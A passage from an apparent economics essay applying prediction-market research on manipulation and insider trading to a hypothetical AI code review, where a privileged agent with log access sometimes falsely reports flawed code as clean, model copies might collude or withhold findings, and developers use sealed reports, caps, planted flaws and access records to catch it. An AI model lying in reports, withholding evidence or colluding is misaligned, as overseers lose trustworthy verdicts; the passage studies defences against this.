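Hanson argues that people who try to manipulate a prediction market usually make it more accurate. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, he responds to the worry that coal and oil companies would pay to distort prices in a market on climate change. He reasons that a manipulator is in effect a noise trader, because its trades have nothing to do with the true value. Other traders expect to profit from those trades, so more of them do research.

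The earlier example from Fishman and Hagerty has ten professionals and no insider. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders made uninformed trading 50 per cent larger, there would be enough profit for 13 professionals, and price precision would rise from 4.33 to 5.33. Without the manipulator, the developer would have to provide a subsidy to get the same increase.

Hanson and Oprea's *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009) formally models a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. The other traders correct for the target they expect on average, so this expected target has no effect on the price. The more uncertain they are about the target, the more profitable informed trading becomes, and the more accurate the price can be. Hanson concedes that a particular trade by a manipulator pushes the price the wrong way, but claims that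 prices are more accurate on average in markets where manipulation is possible.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which half of the traders earned a bonus for high prices. Those traders tried to push prices up, but the others allowed for it and accuracy did not suffer. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some traders stood to gain from what outside observers would forecast, and they too tried to move prices. Other laboratory work has found that determined, well-funded manipulators can stop a market from conveying information and mislead those who rely on it.

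Hanson's argument weakens when the manipulator is also the best-informed participant, because the other traders can correct the price only as far as their own information allows. A reader of *Rah Price Manipulators* described a case in which ordinary research supports 65 per cent and an insider's secret evidence supports 64. The reader asked how the insider could ever move the price to 64 if traders prevent a manipulator from moving it to 66. The reply was that the insider does not move it on a particular occasion, and that the benefit appears only on average. In the code review, traders who resist possible lies would also resist a true report of the log's contents.

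Suppose half of all systems in the code review have a flaw. On four questions in five, the agent truthfully reports what is in the logs. On the rest, it says the code is clean regardless of what is in them. The others know these odds but can't tell which kind a given question is. After the agent says "clean", the chance of a flaw is one in six, so the price should be about 17 cents.

At that price, the next evaluator to run its tests expects to earn 4.6 dollars, more than the 4 dollars the tests cost. If the agent before it always told the truth, it would expect to earn nothing. Hanson's mechanism therefore operates here, and the risk of a lie gives honest evaluators a reason to run tests. The risk has to be substantial, because expected earnings don't cover the cost of testing if the agent misleads on fewer than about 16 per cent of questions.

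If all nine evaluators run independent tests and everyone weights the agent's report correctly, the verdict is right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the nine alone. But when the agent lies and calls flawed code clean, at least six of the nine must find the flaw to overturn its report, which happens 73 per cent of the time. Without the agent, five would be enough, and the nine would catch 90 per cent of flaws.

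If the evaluators simply trust the agent, accuracy falls to 90 per cent, no better than without it. If the agent lied any more often, trusting it would be worse than having no agent. Participants in Kawamura and Vlaseros's experiment tended to trust too much in this way.

The evaluators' reward for correcting the agent also depends on how the market settles. They bet against the agent because they expect to be paid when the answer is revealed. In a market that pays according to the judge's final opinion, they would be paid only if they persuaded the judge, and they would be arguing against an agent that has read logs they have not.

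## Sharing, limiting and detecting privileged information

A developer can admit the privileged agent under rules that set what information participants may use, who sees the evidence, who reports first and how far one report can move the verdict. Each rule either makes some research no longer worth doing or keeps some knowledge from influencing the verdict.

### Which information to restrict

In *Insider Trading In Prediction Markets* (2026), Samuel, Leonard and other economists at the consultancy Cornerstone Research sort informed traders by how they got their advantage. Some did research, such as a French trader known as Theo, who reportedly earned more than $80 million on the 2024 US presidential election with the help of polls he had commissioned. Others, such as a video editor who allegedly bet on what his employer's next YouTube videos would contain, misused confidential information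 that cost them nothing to produce. A third group, such as a political candidate who traded on his own election, could change the outcome. Samuel and colleagues would protect the profits of traders who do research, because those profits pay for it. They accept that trading on misappropriated information can make prices more accurate for a while, but argue that it discourages research and can make prices less accurate in the longer run.

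In the code review, a model that runs more tests than the others has researched information, while one that opens files without permission has misappropriated information. A model can change the outcome if it can edit the code or if its vote decides how the contract settles.

US enforcement against insiders in prediction markets mostly depends on whether a trader betrayed the confidence of whoever supplied the information. Privileged information can crowd out honest evaluators without any such betrayal, because the other nine models lose as much when the developer permits the tenth to use the logs as when it steals them. A developer concerned about its evaluators' incentives should ask whether the other evaluators could have found the same evidence through their own work.

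Participants who can change the outcome they bet on cause a different problem. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses a scoring-rule market in which two traders, Alice and Bob, also vote on the result. If Alice has pushed the price above 50 per cent, she does best to vote "yes". When Bob is unlikely to trade, she predicts his vote and the price reflects the expected outcome. Once his chance of trading passes a threshold, she sets a price that lets them collude and split the profit. A developer would create the same problem by letting jurors bet on their own verdict.

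Macey and Enriques argue from insurance law that such contracts should be kept off exchanges. Insurance law does not recognise a policy on a stranger's life, because the holder would gain from the death without suffering any loss. If the developer bars a model from trading for this reason, the model can still report what it knows outside the market.

Rules against misappropriated information are harder to get right because they also burden honest researchers, who may have to prove where their findings came from and may be penalised by mistake. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as enforcement tightens. In Fishman and Hagerty's market of ten professionals, price precision is 4.14 when the insider trades freely, if we allow fractions of a professional. A costless rule that keeps the insider out raises precision to 4.33. But if enforcement adds about 8 per cent to each professional's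 research costs, enough of them leave to cancel the gain. If it adds 20 per cent, fewer than nine remain and precision falls to 3.88, lower than with no rule.

### Inspecting evidence before paying for it

If the log entry is decisive, the simplest remedy is to show it to every evaluator. The agent then loses its advantage, and a jury gets ten informed votes instead of one. Abaluck's proposal for equal access works this way, and Fishman and Hagerty's result on evenly spread information supports it. But a developer that has not noticed the entry must buy the finding from whichever model has it. The developer then faces what economists call the buyer's inspection paradox, because it cannot judge what the evidence is worth without seeing it and has no need to pay once it has seen it.

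Language models offer a way round the paradox because software can make them forget. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market on this principle and studied how GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 behaved as buyers. It worked as follows:

1. A buyer agent posted a question and the most it could spend.
2. Vendor agents searched a collection of 725 research papers and offered whole passages, each at a set price.
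3. The buyer agent read the three most promising passages and decided which to buy.
4. The software erased the others from its memory, and the buyer agent wrote its answer from what it had paid for. It could also post follow-up questions.

Answers were better when the buyer agents could read passages before buying than when they saw only details such as titles. Larger budgets also helped. The models did not always buy sensibly, so the researchers tested them by offering two paraphrases of the same passage, so that buying both would waste money. The models often chose better when the prompt had them imagine a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. The sellers had little room for strategy because a formula set prices based on citation counts.

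A real seller could profit by choosing what to show. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example that fits the code review. A buyer puts the chance of a flaw at 10 per cent. One log entry raises it to 40 per cent, and a second entry explains away much of the first and lowers the chance to 20 per cent. If the buyer pays for the expected improvement in its logarithmic score, the first entry alone looks about seven times as valuable as both together, so the agent earns more by hiding the second. A buyer who knew that the agent had both entries could treat its silence as a warning, but the other nine models do not know who has read the logs.

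Their Recursive Inspection Protocol lets the buyer's agent consult the market about an offer before deciding whether to accept it. Other sellers can supply missing context, and the buyer can consult the market about that context in the same way, up to a fixed depth. The buyer also keeps everything it bought for its final decision. Suppose a buyer is choosing between rice and legumes. One seller says that raw legumes are toxic, and another adds that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer used the second fact only to assess the first and then discarded it, it would settle for rice although boiled legumes are better. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a rational buyer who does not yet know what the market will offer cannot expect to do better with any other protocol in which its decisions depend only on information it has paid for.

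The protocol cannot help if nobody else knows the missing context. If only the tenth model has read the logs, no other seller can offer the second entry, no matter how deep the inspection goes.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a related scheme for training AI models. It avoids this gap by running many copies of one model, all with the same information. Each copy may add evidence or stay silent. A human then uses all the evidence shown to judge how much each contribution improved the decision, and rewards the copies accordingly. In equilibrium, only the first copy contributes, and it chooses evidence that no later copy could profitably challenge. A developer that knew which model had read the logs could copy it, logs included, and reward the copies for exposing one another's omissions. A fixed number of copies might collude, so it must always be possible that another copy will join.

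Even without collusion, the agent may withhold a true finding. In their example, a cheap piece of evidence correctly supports one option, an equally cheap rebuttal wrongly supports the other, and answering the rebuttal costs 100 times as much as the decision is worth, so the first copy says nothing. In the code review, a log entry might reveal a flaw, a plausible excuse might explain it away, and only an expensive repeat of the training run could refute the excuse.

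Sharing evidence also makes evaluators more alike, which worsened the forecasts in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. A developer can preserve some of the differences between evaluators by collecting their own judgements before showing them the log entry.

### Sealed reports before the agent speaks

In the earlier example with Hanson's scoring rule, the agent knew the answers to half the questions and always reported first, so only one of the nine evaluators still found it worth paying 4 dollars for tests before seeing the price.

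The developer could instead keep the nine reports sealed until all are in, and hear the agent last. It could then go through the reports in random order and pay each evaluator for what its report added to the earlier ones. An evaluator's expected earnings would no longer depend on whether the agent knew the answer. Alternatively, the developer could score each sealed report on its own, as described earlier.

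The table compares the costs. The size of the payments is set by *b*, which in every row but the first is about as low as it can be while keeping all nine evaluators working. The payouts include the agent's share and are averaged over questions the agent can and cannot answer.

| Arrangement | *b* | Evaluators that test | Accuracy when the agent does not know | Average payout per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
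| Agent first | 100 | 1 | 70% | $39 |
| Agent first, larger subsidy | 162 | 9 | 90% | $92 |
| Sealed reports first, shared score | 81 | 9 | 90% | $46 |
| Sealed reports, each scored alone | 49 | 9 | 90% | $53 |

If the developer seals the reports and hears the agent last, all nine evaluators keep working, at half the cost of a larger subsidy. Scoring each report alone costs slightly more. With a shared score, the developer avoids paying twice for the same finding but must estimate how much the evaluators' errors overlap to work out what each report added.

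Sealed reports waste some testing, because the evaluators spend 36 dollars on tests for every question and the agent supplies the answer to half of the questions anyway. The evaluators could skip the tests on that half if the agent reported first and they saw the price before paying. A smaller *b* also reduces what the agent loses by lying. An agent that moves the price to 10 per cent when it could have moved it almost to 100 gives up about 230 dollars when *b* is 100, 187 dollars when it is 81 and 113 when it is 49. The developer could keep that loss large by using a larger *b* for the agent than for the evaluators.

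The extra tests do help the developer check the agent. The agent in the earlier example calls the code clean on one question in five regardless of what the logs show, so it lies on a tenth of all questions. Suppose the developer investigates whenever the agent disagrees with the majority of the sealed reports. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the developer investigates 18 per cent of questions and catches 90 per cent of the lies. If their errors are as closely correlated as in Kohli's panel, it investigates 31 per cent and catches 74 per cent.

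Paying evaluators for effort instead of accuracy can work even on questions that nobody will ever settle. The developer would spend 36 dollars per question to cover the nine sets of tests. A record of the tests would show that an evaluator ran them, but the evaluator could still ignore the results. The developer could check for this by occasionally planting a flaw that the tests are sure to reveal and withholding payment from any evaluator that fails to report it.

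### A cap on how far one participant can move the verdict

Some exchanges limit how much one person can stake. PredictIt, a US political betting market, had a limit of $850, according to PredictStreet's *The Liquidity Paradox* (2026). *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) compared more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Its main result, quoted in Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, was that 93 per cent of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 per cent on Kalshi and 67 per cent on Polymarket.

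The study shows that markets can forecast well with small stakes, but it does not show that the limit made PredictIt more accurate. The exchanges had different customers and listed different contracts, and doing better than chance is a low standard. Few people have decisive private information about a national election, so the comparison also provides little evidence about insiders.

Position limits can also discourage research. Samuel and colleagues describe legal scholar Andrew Verstein's argument that these limits can substitute for insider trading laws, since both reduce what informed traders take from everyone else. They add that a limit set too low stops researchers from recovering their costs. A trader who spends $850 on contracts at 50 cents each can gain at most $850, which would not pay for polls like Theo's.

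Limits are better suited to participants who can change the outcome. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) treats a trader's information and ability to change the outcome as separate advantages, and includes the costs of acting and of getting caught. Someone who holds 1,000 contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens gains $100 on average by raising its probability by 10 percentage points. A limit of 100 contracts would reduce that gain to $10, which may not be worth the effort or the risk.

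In the code review, the developer could cap how far each participant moves the odds. Suppose the agent still reports first, *b* is 100, and nobody may multiply or divide the odds by more than 7/3, the largest change an evaluator's tests justify. The agent can then move the price from 50 cents only as far as 70 or 30, and later traders take the agent for another evaluator. Seven of the nine evaluators find testing worthwhile, up from one. Accuracy rises from 70 to 87 per cent on the questions the agent cannot answer, but falls from 100 to 92 per cent on those it can. Overall accuracy rises from 85 to 90 per cent. Sealed reports without a cap would raise it to 95 per cent, because the agent could still settle every question it can answer.

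A cap gives better protection if the agent lies. If it calls flawed code clean, the seven evaluators would overturn its report 76 per cent of the time, whereas without a cap an agent they trusted could settle the verdict alone. The cap fails if the agent can trade repeatedly or through several copies of itself, so the developer has to know which accounts belong to the same agent.

### What trading records can reveal

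The developer has to identify the privileged agent before applying a cap or a special order of reports only to that agent. US stock market regulators are good at spotting people who, shortly before news that moves a stock's price, buy unusually large amounts of options that pay off only if the price moves sharply (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Prediction Market Surveillance* (2026)). Every contract on a prediction market is an all-or-nothing bet on an event, so a large bet shortly before the event is less unusual.

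How much an insider stands out also depends on how many others know the same thing. Samuel and colleagues explain that several insiders with the same information race to use it, causing sudden jumps in volume and price. A lone insider can trade gradually and blend in with the noise traders. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (2026) models an insider under steady surveillance that focuses on large orders, and finds that the insider keeps its orders at a stable size even as the announcement approaches. Higher penalties cannot simply make up for weaker investigation. A single privileged agent among ten models is therefore likely to be hard to detect.

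*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) uses an index that is in effect the reverse of Bartlett and O'Hara's order-flow score, so it falls to 0 when all the orders are in the same direction. A value near 0 may mean that traders agree, or that someone is manipulating a thinly traded market. In the code review, it could also mean that nine honest evaluators ran similar tests and got the same result.

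Another clue is whether a price change lasts. Nechepurenko treats lasting changes as a sign of informed trading and reversals as a sign of temporary pressure. After the presidential debate of June 2024, the price of a Trump victory on Polymarket rose by 11 cents, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting point. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, it rose by 11 cents and stayed there. Everyone could see the news in both cases, so the lasting rise does not point to privileged information.

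Similarly, 20 correct answers in a row would show that a model knows more than its peers, but not whether it has read the logs. An evaluator that is right 70 per cent of the time has less than one chance in a thousand of achieving this, but an exceptionally skilled one that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance. As Macey and Enriques point out, trading data can reveal an advantage without showing that the trader breached a duty to get it.

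The type of question may better indicate where insiders are active. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, 87.5 per cent of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date. For a developer, the equivalent warning sign is a question whose answer is in a file that some participants can open.

A developer can also collect evidence that an exchange lacks. It can record which model opened which file, and run a copy of a suspected model without access to that file. If the copy still finds the flaw, the original probably did not need the file. This requires a second evaluation, and the copy may have to answer several times before any difference between the two is clear.

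### What the platforms changed in 2026

Prediction markets have begun to ask traders about their access to information as well as studying their trades. In comments to their US regulator, Kalshi and Polymarket acknowledged that uninformed traders leave, or demand better prices, when they think insiders are exploiting them. Polymarket's US exchange published new integrity rules on 20 March 2026, and Kalshi announced further safeguards three days later, according to Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026). Kalshi's measures aim to stop politicians trading on their own campaigns, and athletes and referees trading on their own leagues. Kalshi compares traders' names with lists of paid campaign staff and searches social media and employment records (ABC News, *'Survival is at stake'*, 2026).

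In June, Kalshi began scoring markets by their risk of insider trading or manipulation. It now collects employment information from traders in markets with certain scores, and users can report suspected abuse on any market.

The results so far are counts of enforcement activity. The Defiant's *Kalshi Reports 150+ Insider-Trading Investigations in Q1* (2026) reports more than 150 investigations in the first quarter of 2026, over 100 blocked trades and at least 20 referrals to law enforcement. Kalshi had told ABC News that it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and had already passed that number in the first quarter, so the two counts disagree. Neither count measures whether skilled traders became more willing to take part or whether prices became more accurate. The employment checks are also too recent to have affected the first-quarter figures.

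AI evaluators could make a similar declaration by listing the files they had read before each question, and the developer could check the list against its access records. But if the other evaluators saw the declarations, they might defer to the privileged agent as people deferred to the expert in Kawamura and Vlaseros's experiment. The developer could avoid this by withholding the declarations until it had collected the sealed reports.
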